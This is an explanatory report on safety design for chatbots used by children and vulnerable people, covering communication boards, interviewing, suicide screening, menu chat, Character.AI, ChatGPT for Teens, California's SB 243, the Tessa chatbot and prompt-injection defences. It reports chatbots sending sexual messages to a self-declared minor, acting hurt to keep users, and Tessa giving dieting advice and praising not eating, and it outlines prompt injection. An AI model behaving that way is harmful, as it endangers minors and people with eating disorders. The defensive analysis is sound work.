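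In an earlier study, Diane Bryen listed the words people need to talk about crime and abuse, then looked for them in three major American symbol sets. The sets could represent only 39% to 81% of the words, according to Bornman, Bryen and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing the Risk of Being a Victim of Crime in South Africa*. To build a better board, Bornman and colleagues asked 36 people, mostly teachers and therapists, which words someone would need to report a crime, abuse or neglect. The participants worked in four groups, one for each language, and each group chose 53 to 59 words.

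Only five words appeared on all four lists: "hit", "man", "sad", "sore" and "woman". About 70 appeared on just one. The difference in languages may explain some of this, but it is still risky to expect a single panel of experts to think of everything. The researchers had to create a picture for "threaten" because the most widely used symbol set in South Africa had none. They added an alphabet and a drawing of a body to their design so that people could go beyond the listed words.

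It may be too late to add a missing word after the event. Hoyden About Town (2008), an Australian blog, quotes a support worker's account of a student called Caroline, whom a taxi driver sexually assaulted on the way to school. Her communication book did not contain the words "rape" or "penis". The police would not allow anyone to add them, because a court would see that as leading the witness.

Abusers may also seek out people who cannot report them. *Sexual assault and adults with a disability* (Murray and Powell, 2008) quotes two workers at a Sydney sexual assault service who knew of an offender in at least three care facilities. He always chose clients with little or no speech.

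*AAC Communication Partners' Knowledge of Abuse-Related Vocabulary Organization on AAC Devices*, a survey presented in April 2026, found that AAC devices still had limited vocabulary for abuse and that most had no single folder for it. Many of the people who support AAC users were uncomfortable teaching these words. Most chatbot users are much less confined, since they can close the app and call someone. The comparison with AAC users applies most closely to people who would tell a chatbot something they would not tell anyone else.

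### Open invitations in interviews with children

The police worried about leading Caroline because the words an interviewer supplies can end up in a witness's account. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) describes a protocol that the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) developed to reduce this risk with children. The interviewer first explains that the child can say "I don't know" or correct the interviewer, then lets the child practise by describing an ordinary recent event. The main part of the interview begins with an open invitation, such as "Tell me everything that happened." The interviewer follows up with the child's own words ("You mentioned a car. Tell me more about that"), and then asks when, where or who.

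Option-posing questions come last, and only if essential details are still missing. These ask about something the child has not mentioned and require a yes, a no or a choice between answers, as in "Did it hurt?" Children have to search their memory to respond to an open invitation, but they can answer an option-posing question by accepting someone else's suggestion, which young children are especially likely to do.

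In laboratory studies, where researchers know what happened, answers to open prompts are more likely to be accurate. In real investigations, each free-recall prompt brought out three to five times as much information as a more focused one. When interviewers followed the protocol, preschoolers made more than 80% of their first disclosures of sexual abuse in response to free-recall prompts. Lamb and colleagues helped create the protocol, but the field studies they cite covered four countries.

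Language models don't automatically interview this way. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, showed a short video to 78 children aged six to eight. Either an untrained adult or ChatGPT then questioned each child, with a researcher reading ChatGPT's questions aloud. ChatGPT had instructions based on interviewing guidelines, but 63% of its questions were closed, compared with 58% of the adults'.

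Questions of the recommended types produced an average of 1.58 correct details each, compared with 0.97 for other questions. They also produced more incorrect details, 0.18 compared with 0.12. About 10% of the details from recommended questions were therefore wrong, compared with 11% from other questions, so the main gain was in the number of details. However, this was a weak test of open invitations because nearly all the recommended questions asked for a specific detail, such as who or where.

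Even a good invitation works only if the child is willing to answer. Lamb and colleagues note that more than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse in formal interviews, even when there is clear evidence of it. A revised protocol puts more effort into building trust and giving emotional support. Several studies have found that it leads more children to disclose, according to *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol*. An empty text box offers no such support, and someone who is ashamed or afraid may leave it blank.

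### Asking everyone the same question

A fixed question has an advantage over an invitation to talk because it can raise a subject the person would have avoided. Between 4.6% and 11.6% of adults who go to emergency departments for non-psychiatric reasons report suicidal thoughts when staff ask, according to *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*.

DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, studied 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 at a hospital in Baltimore. Nurses asked each patient four questions, which took less than two minutes, and a yes to any of them counted as positive. Of the 2,241 who screened positive, 1,229 (54.8%) had not come in about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Many of these had other psychiatric or behavioural problems, so staff might have identified their risk without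 the screen. But the screen also identified patients who had come in with purely medical complaints. Those who screened positive later returned because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour at about seven times the rate of those who screened negative.

Some patients answered no to every question even though they had come in because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. DeVylder and colleagues put their share at 14.8%, but left these patients out of the denominator. The correct figure is 150 out of 1,162, or about 13%.

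The screen also raises many false alarms. In its original test, it identified 96.9% of young people at risk and correctly cleared 87.6% of the others. If 50 of every 1,000 patients were at risk, it would find about 48 of them and miss two, but it would also flag 118 who were not at risk, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. A hospital can handle this because a clinician talks to everyone who screens positive, but a chatbot with no staff behind it has no one to do that.

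Asking the question has to be followed by further support. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* describes a programme that reduced suicide attempts by 28% in the year after an emergency visit. Patients received a safety plan and details of further care, followed by a year of supportive phone calls.

These results are compatible with the research on interviewing children. An investigator needs an accurate account of an event, and a false yes could help convict an innocent person, whereas a false yes on a screening form usually leads to an unnecessary conversation. Screening also finds only the dangers its questions cover, so a child who is being abused could truthfully answer no to all four questions about suicide. A chatbot whose users might disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts should therefore ask directly about the most serious dangers,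 after its opening text box and before its ordinary menu.

### Three kinds of emergency exit

The simplest exit is a permanent button marked "I need help now". It works from every screen and requires no interpretation of language, but people have to recognise that they are in danger and be willing to press it. Someone who has taken six tablets and feels fine may do neither. The CSA Centre's *Advice guide 6. Responding to children with SEND* (2026), UK guidance on children with special educational needs and disabilities, warns that children who depend on adults for intimate care may find it harder to recognise inappropriate touching. Many of the patients in Baltimore revealed suicidal thoughts only when a nurse asked, and they might not have pressed a button either. Naming particular dangers on the button would help some people but create another list that leaves some dangers out.

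An escape option can instead connect the user to a person. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers posing as young people tested several products between January and April 2026. One of them, Sonar, is provided by schools and uses AI to suggest replies and flag concerns, but a human coach sends every message. When the researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member called the emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A person can also judge when calling a parent would be dangerous.

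This result is encouraging, but it comes from a few simulated crises. Common Sense Media also receives some of its funding from companies whose technology it evaluates, although it states that they have no say in its findings. Human help is hard to provide on a large scale. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people, while Wysa has more than six million users. The staff can also fail, for instance by approving the AI's suggestions without thinking. Fifteen minutes is too long to wait with a suspected heart attack, so the exit must also tell people to call an ambulance.

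The third approach is to let people type and have software watch for signs of danger. It can catch a disclosure from someone who would never press an emergency button, but only if the software recognises it. None of the eight assistants that Kocaballi and colleagues tested in 2018 gave an appropriate response to "My partner attacked me". Language models interpret such sentences far better, but detection still sometimes fails. Another school app in the 2026 tests, Alongside, alerts counsellors when a chat suggests danger, yet it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor who relied on that label could have missed the student. Flagging more messages would reduce such misses but give counsellors more false alarms to check.

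Software can detect a danger and then dismiss it because of a badly designed follow-up question. Wysa let teenagers leave its suicide pathway after a single denial, with no further check. Some of the Baltimore patients denied the thoughts that had brought them to hospital. An app that has detected signs of danger should therefore not treat one "no" as conclusive, and should keep offering a way to reach a person.

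## Have fixed menus protected children online?

A fixed menu can stop strangers from sending a child anything harmful, though it can also stop the child from reporting abuse. Makers of children's online games adopted menus to protect children from strangers long before large language models appeared. Players could send each other only messages from an approved list. More recently, one company restricted what teenagers could say to its AI characters. There are good accounts of how people got around such restrictions, but hardly any figures on how many children the restrictions protected.

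### Safe words and safe sentences

In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online game based on its film *Hercules*. Randy Farmer, whose company advised on the project, describes the discussions in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). When Farmer asked how to decide whether a message was acceptable, Disney answered that no child should be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". The designers could not rely on complaints to meet this standard, because a child who doesn't recognise a sexual remark won't report it. Farmer's company said that meeting it would require extremely expensive moderation, so the game could have no chat.

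Someone at Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. The project's manager had already tried this at KA-Worlds, an online world meant to connect sick children in different hospitals. The team had spent several weeks building drop-down menus of basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as cars and animals. The first 14-year-old boy to try them produced a crude innuendo about a giraffe and a rabbit within minutes, and KA-Worlds abandoned the idea.

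Letting users combine words from menus made the database system NLMenu flexible, but in a children's game it makes the menus almost impossible to vet. Suppose a sentence has five slots with 40 safe words for each. The designers can check all 200 entries in a few minutes, but there are 40⁵ = 102,400,000 possible sentences, and reading them at one per second would take more than three years. Checking the words individually is not enough, because the meaning of a sentence depends on all its words together. Proving the grammar correct wouldn't help either, since an innuendo can be grammatical.

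Many later children's sites used whitelist chat, in which players write their own messages using only words from an approved list. In a 2014 blog post, Lana Yarosh described a player in the game Petpet Park who combined permitted words with hints about landmarks to discuss where people lived, which the rules forbade. A live monitor removed the player almost at once, but Yarosh warned that in other cases the harm could happen before a monitor acted. She concluded that whitelists work only alongside live monitoring, which reintroduces the cost that Farmer's company had warned Disney about.

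Disney next tried whole sentences. Brian Bowman, who ran the online side of a block of pre-teen programmes called Zoog Disney, proposed dozens of prepared messages suited to the activities in a simple virtual world. Farmer's company built it, and Disney ran it for about six months. Farmer doubted it was ever very popular. The idea returned in 2002 as SpeedChat, in the online game Toontown. Players picked a subject and then a sentence from a submenu, and the game filled in details such as the name of an object they needed for a quest.

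A designer can read 50 complete sentences in minutes and remove any that could be an insult or an innuendo. Players can still agree on private meanings for the remaining sentences, but a child who hasn't learned the code won't understand it. The KA-Worlds sentence, by contrast, could upset a child who had never met its author. Whole sentences are therefore a good defence against unwanted remarks from strangers, but a much weaker one once someone has persuaded a child to cooperate, as a person who wants to exploit a child will try to do.

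Toontown also let two players chat freely, outside the menu, if they had a parent's permission and had exchanged a secret code. Disney expected children to exchange these codes in person, for instance on the playground, so that they would chat freely only with people they already knew. But players found ways to pass codes to strangers inside the game, as Schneier also noted in *Ubiquity of Communication* (2007). They could not send a code directly through SpeedChat, so they used other features of the game. Farmer had warned Disney in 1996 that players can communicate through almost anything a game lets them change.

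A commenter on Schneier's post described a stricter system in an online world for Barbie fans. To unlock free chat, a girl had to plug her friend's doll-shaped music player into her own computer. The friends therefore had to meet in person, or at least hand over the player, whereas Toontown only assumed that they would.

Farmer gives no figures for how many Toontown players reached strangers this way, or how many came to harm. Most children may never have tried. The story shows that SpeedChat did not reliably keep strangers apart, but children may still have been safer with it than with open chat. Even a menu that nobody could bypass would have limits. Yarosh points out that no filter can make children kind to each other or stop them from leaving someone out.

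### When the other party is a machine

Toontown's SpeedChat menu limited what players could send, and therefore what other players could receive. Giving a child a menu of messages to send to a chatbot does not limit the chatbot's replies in the same way, so the nearest equivalent to SpeedChat is a chatbot that can give only approved replies, whether or not the child's messages are also restricted.

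A scripted chatbot is safer than a stranger in one respect, because it will not look for another way to reach the child. The child may still look for a way out of the menu, as Toontown's players did, and entering a false date of birth is much easier than secretly passing a code. Combinations also remain a problem, because characters, settings and plot choices that are acceptable separately can add up to a story the designers would not have approved.

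### Character.AI replaces chat with stories

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, more than 10 million of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited these users to two hours a day in the meantime and planned to lower that limit gradually. Several families had sued the company, including the family of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide minutes after interacting with one of its characters. The company also cited questions from regulators.

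Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes Stories, the feature Character.ai gave teenagers in place of chat. The user chose two or three characters and a genre, then wrote a premise or had the software generate one. An AI system told the story, stopping often to let the user choose what happened next.

Stories was therefore only partly a fixed menu. Users typed the premise in their own words, so a teenager could begin with almost any situation, including one from their own life. Designers also could not read the story in advance, because the AI system wrote it as the user went along. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company promised Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats, but that safety advocates were unconvinced.

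The change kept the characters but removed the feature that most resembled a relationship, a back-and-forth conversation with no set end. In a statement quoted by Dataconomy, the company said that teenagers could "continue engaging with their favorite Characters in a safety-first setting". It is hard to guess whether a teenager who had become attached to a character would find a branching story with it a relief, a poor substitute or a reminder of the lost conversations, and no published study seems to have tested this.

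There is also little evidence on where teenagers went afterwards. Suppose 100 of them had used open chat, and 30 then claimed to be adults, 40 moved to another chatbot and 30 stopped. Character.AI's records could show no known minors using open chat, although 70 of the 100 still used it there or elsewhere. Teenagers could both get past the age checks and find other chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes its age checks as weak and says that young people still got in. That evidence is anecdotal, and it may reflect the older checks, because the study refers to the November cut-off as a future event. As for other services, two-thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot by 2026, according to a survey by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute.

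The best available account of how teenagers felt about such restrictions is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. One person said that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others wanted platforms to block sexual material without taking away the comfort and creative play. Another had stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared that hackers might identify them.

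The same posts also help explain why a company might close open chat instead of filtering it. One user told a character that they were underage, and the character kept sending unwanted sexual messages. Others described giving up sleep and schoolwork, or feeling guilty about leaving a chatbot that acted hurt. The posts cannot show whether the restriction reduced these problems, because they cover several platforms and the researchers did not compare the periods before and after it. People who write about chatbots on Reddit also probably feel more strongly about them than most teenagers do.

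On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It expected to complete a sale by early December at the latest, and said it would shut down the platform if it received no suitable bid. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business in court papers as unsustainable even without its legal costs. These sources don't show that ending teenage chat caused the bankruptcy, or how much revenue the company lost by ending it. The bankruptcy also gives no reason to think that a healthier company couldn't afford such a restriction.

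### ChatGPT for Teens keeps the text box

OpenAI lets teenagers type whatever they like instead of limiting them to a menu. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, its ordinary chatbot with extra settings and filters, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company moves users there automatically if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, lists restrictions on conversations about suicide, self-harm and sex. The chatbot is also not supposed to suggest that it has feelings. Study mode gives hints and questions instead of finished homework, and parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

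The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August on accounts registered to teenagers, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Some protections worked. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) adds that it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Other protections failed, and OpenAI disputed much of the criticism.

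| Protection | What the testers found | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Referrals to crisis services | The chatbot missed more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought necessary | Its own data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s |
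| Age estimates | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 | The system needs several signals and can take two weeks, with some added protection meanwhile |
| Study mode | Teenagers could ask for the answer, or leave during hours a parent had set for study | Letting them leave study hours is deliberate |

The dispute about alerts is hard to settle from the published results. The testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system responded more to an account's history than to the severity of a message. But accounts that old would probably have finished linking, so OpenAI's explanation also fits. A better test would be to keep accounts linked for weeks with only harmless conversations, then send one serious message from each.

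OpenAI's response about crisis referrals is weaker, because the number of referrals doesn't show how many were missed. A chatbot that made 60 referrals in 80 conversations that called for one would miss 25%. If it made 70 in 100 such conversations the next month, it would make more referrals but miss 30%. The testers' figure is also limited, because they wrote the prompts and decided which ones deserved a referral. Even so, the institute had set a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms, and the chatbot fell short on three.

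The test did not include a menu, so it cannot show whether Stories was safer. It suggests that an open chatbot can refuse explicit requests more reliably than it can recognise a teenager who needs help. A badly chosen option can also undo a restriction, even without free text. In Study mode, teenagers could avoid the tutoring by selecting "Show me the answer".

Emotional dependence is harder to deal with than explicit content or homework. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums and 139 from parents' forums. Teenagers raised attachment and dependence in 19% of their posts, more than any other risk, and sexual content in 6%. Berkane and colleagues argue that content filters and age checks cannot catch this kind of reliance. A single message about a quarrel with a friend looks harmless, and so does the reply. Closing open chat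 limits the habit as well as the content, which is an argument for Character.AI's approach. But it also removes the emotional support that teenagers mentioned as a benefit in 27% of their posts.

### How the law treats limited chatbots

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states by August 2026. One of them, California's SB 243, became law after the governor approved it in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that this definition covers most general-purpose language models, because it depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended.

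The law allows open chat for minors and doesn't require menus. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

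Three kinds of systems are exempt. The first is systems used for customer service and similar business tasks. The second is stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The third is video game characters that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated subjects.

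The video-game exemption is the closest the law comes to rewarding a limited chatbot, and it depends on what the chatbot can say. A game could let children type anything and still qualify, as long as its characters could talk only about the game. Limiting users to a menu would not be enough unless the menu also kept the language model off the forbidden subjects. The exemption's use of the word "cannot" favours scripted characters, because a lawyer can check every line. Stories would be a difficult case, because it resembles a game but a user's premise could introduce any of the forbidden subjects.

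Under the exemption, a game character that can't discuss self-harm falls outside SB 243's definition, so the duty to refer users to a crisis service does not apply to it. If a child tells a shopkeeper in a fantasy game that she wants to die, the character can reply with a list of items for sale without violating SB 243. An earlier California Assembly analysis listed only customer-service bots as an exclusion. A later California Legislature analysis reports that amendments had added exclusions for video games and smart speakers, and that the bill had lost some support because of the latest changes, which also replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

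In the week of Character.AI's announcement, senators went further by introducing a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the company's own ban a good first step but argued that it left the design unchanged for adults, who can also become dependent. She also told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had grown attached to its chatbots. Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son's suicide, called its age-checking plan "meaningless" unless it explained how the checks would work.

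Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposes blanket bans because they deprive children of a useful tool, and universal age checks because they force companies to collect more personal information from everyone. Ambrose instead proposes an optional "child flag". Parents would set it once on a device, and services with age-restricted content would have to check for it. The flag would protect privacy better than a face scan and be harder to evade than a form asking for a date of birth, but it would not protect children whose parents never turned it on.

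Ambrose also wants parents to have better controls, such as time limits and content filters. That depends on parents knowing what to control, and Berkane and colleagues found that parents often seemed to be worried about something other than what needed controlling. Parents' posts mentioned sexual content as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers' posts, but only 5% of parents' posts, or about seven, mentioned emotional support as a benefit. Parents who ask on Reddit about their child's chatbot have also probably just discovered something alarming, so they may not be typical of parents in general.

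## What does limiting the assistant's replies add?

California's exemption for video games depends on what a character can say, regardless of what the child types. Developers can limit an assistant's side of a conversation by making it choose from approved replies, choose from approved actions, or write its own text in a fixed format. Users can still type anything, but software has to interpret it.

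### Choosing from approved replies

In a free-text version of the medicine helper, the pharmacist might write a few dozen replies, and the program would match each message to one of them using a method such as keywords or a language model. When a man types "can I have a glass of wine with these?", the program finds the closest match and shows him the alcohol paragraph word for word. This guarantees that users see only sentences the pharmacist has approved, but the program may still choose a reply that doesn't answer the question.

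Small error rates add up over a conversation. If the program picks the right reply 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 14% of three-turn conversations (1 − 0.95³) and 40% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one wrong reply. Real errors would probably cluster, with several in a conversation about an unusual question and none in one about a common question.

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in young women, made such errors. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team wrote Tessa's replies in advance and then reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. Tessa asked open questions and usually responded with encouragement. When it asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work.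 Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise a moment when they had felt confident.

Both replies would have been fine after the answers the team expected. The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording, so that Tessa thanked users for thinking about a goal, whatever it was. This wording avoids congratulating someone for starving, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address the starving. For some questions, the team also added a separate reply for negative answers, which an algorithm detected from their tone.

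The crisis check caused errors of its own. One user wrote that negative conversations about her body were only hurting her, and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the program kept looping until she gave up and left. The team kept the check anyway, in case it caught a real emergency. After many fixes, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of users' messages, although they were judging their own chatbot and had no fixed standard for what counted as an error. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a health program.

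### What happened to Tessa

The scripted version did fairly well in a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa's programme or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group at both three and six months, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Broader symptoms of eating disorders also improved more at three months, but not at six, and the chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in a thin ideal. At six months, the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot. The trial is evidence for that version of Tessa, although a waiting list is a weak comparison.

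The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass, a company that ran Tessa for free, added generative AI later that year, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Tessa could then compose new answers as well as use its script.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving her screenshots.

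The charity and the company disagree about how this happened. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass had not consulted the charity about the generative feature, that NEDA would not have approved it, and that staff thought the original closed system was still running. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, and that its answers carried disclaimers. In one such disclaimer, Tessa recommended seeing a healthcare provider about weight loss. Neither news report quotes the contract, so we can't tell from them who was right about it. The disclaimers were a poor safeguard because diet tips can worsen an eating disorder as soon as someone reads them.

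They also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over a bag of chips. Rauws said the advice came from the script, not from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added a reply that the experts never approved.

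NEDA's plans for its human helpline are also disputed. Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that the charity had intended Tessa to replace the helpline's staff. Thompson later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions. But in March she had emailed volunteers to announce a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and she named Tessa as the resource NEDA would provide.

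*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original version used a proprietary algorithm, and cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence. This argument is only partly convincing, because the algorithm helped choose between prepared replies but couldn't write new ones, and a program with no AI could also have praised someone for not eating.

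The trial's results applied to a version of Tessa that visitors to the website were no longer using. An organisation that relies on approved replies therefore needs to check them after every update. It could send the chatbot several hundred test messages and have a program check that each reply exactly matches one on file. This test wouldn't show whether the replies were suitable, but it would probably have revealed that Tessa had started generating its own.

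### Choosing from approved actions

An assistant that can cancel orders or send emails can do harm without saying anything wrong. One risk is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to protect assistants against this. One of the simplest is the action-selector design.

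The developers write a fixed list of actions. In the paper's customer-service example, the chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the password or payment settings. The customer types a request in their own words, and the model translates it into one of the listed actions. Ordinary software then carries out the action without passing the results back to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to a "switch" statement, a programming instruction that runs one of several pieces of code.

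Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of actions guarantees that it cannot take any other action. Instructions hidden in a file or web page cannot influence its choice either, because the model never reads the data that its actions return. But the model can still choose the wrong action. If it sends someone to the password page instead of their last order, they lose a few seconds. If the list includes "cancel my repeat prescription", a misunderstanding could leave a patient without medicine, even though the action was permitted. A customer may also unknowingly paste in a harmful message, so the researchers suggest removing the customer's text before the model writes any reply.

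Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces flexibility. In one of their examples, a computer assistant finds all the tax-related files and moves them to a folder. With fixed commands, whoever writes the commands has to do most of the work, and the user mostly loses the model's ability to search by meaning. They also consider a furniture shop whose chatbot accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list. It would wrongly block harmless requests that were very different from those the developers had anticipated. This is the coverage problem again, but customers discover it only after typing a request, whereas a menu would show them the available options beforehand.

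Less restrictive designs recover some of what the fixed list loses. To find invoices, the assistant could give each file to a separate copy of the model that can answer only yes or no. Another part of the system would then act on the answers, so a malicious file could affect only how the system treated that file. This works only for tasks that can be split into small, separate questions. Another design lets the assistant plan its actions before it reads any outside data. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it could still change what the email says.

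### Writing text that must fit a schema

A schema describes the format an answer must have. It might require a field called "topic" that contains one of four words, and another called "tablets" that contains a whole number. Software often needs answers in this form because it can't reliably extract the same information from a paragraph. Many schemas use JSON, a standard way of writing labelled fields as text.

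Developers can ask a model to follow a schema, or they can enforce it through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to one:

P′(token) = P(token) / Z for each allowed token

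Here Z is the total probability that the model originally gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the medicine helper uses a model to sort typed messages into its four topics, and a woman writes that she has taken six tablets by mistake. If each topic is a single token, the model might give 90% to "overdose", 6% to "dose", 3% to "side effects" and 1% to the other two topics combined. "Overdose" is not on the list, so Z is 0.10, and the software picks "dose" with 60% probability and "side effects" with 30%. The answer fits the schema but doesn't show that the model gave 90% to a topic outside the list.

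Designers could record Z and treat a low value as a warning, but the warning would be unreliable. A model whose instructions list the four topics may output "dose" without any enforcement even when it fits poorly, much as people pick a listed answer in a survey when none quite fits. Adding "none of these" to the schema would at least give the model a valid way to indicate that no topic fits.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a schema cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that fits it, as long as the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. Enforcement divides that probability by the total probability of all outputs that fit the schema, which is at most one. For example, if a model gives 60% to the correct topic and 25% to words that aren't topics, enforcement raises the correct topic to 60/75, or 80%. If the schema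 excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

Enforcing a schema can guarantee a reply's format, but not that its content is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. All of them produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test of three models, enforcing the schema hardly changed the accuracy of the values, and GPT-5.4's share of valid answers fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six enforcement systems on about 10,000 schemas from real software and found gaps in all six. Developers therefore need to check that their system supports every rule in their schema.

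### Does a fixed format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggested that fixed formats might make models worse at reasoning. It tested several models on school arithmetic problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of them in ordinary text but 49% when it had to follow a JSON schema. Fixed formats did better on tasks with a fixed set of answers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash became much more accurate at choosing between 49 possible diseases. Part of the loss in reasoning came from the order of the fields. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON answers always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before working anything out.

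In *Say What You Mean*, a reply posted in November 2024, Kurt objected that the comparison used different prompts for text and JSON. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four percentage points higher on all three reasoning tasks when the output format was enforced. Kurt was writing for .txt, a company that sells software for enforcing formats, but the faults he found in the prompts were real.

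Newer studies mostly attribute less of the loss to enforcement. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models. Among the six with publicly available weights, asking for a format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. For three of the four commercial models, asking for a format lowered scores little or not at all. Letting a model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that, with matched prompts and formats, enforcement did at least as well as free generation across eleven open models.

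*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, tested three models and found that enforcing JSON output reduced accuracy more than asking for it did. But most of that evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25.3 points. The other two models lost 1.2 and 4.4 points, and the 4.4-point figure was noisy.

Task difficulty also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four models 100 hard mathematics problems and asked them to reason either in ordinary text or in a detailed JSON form.

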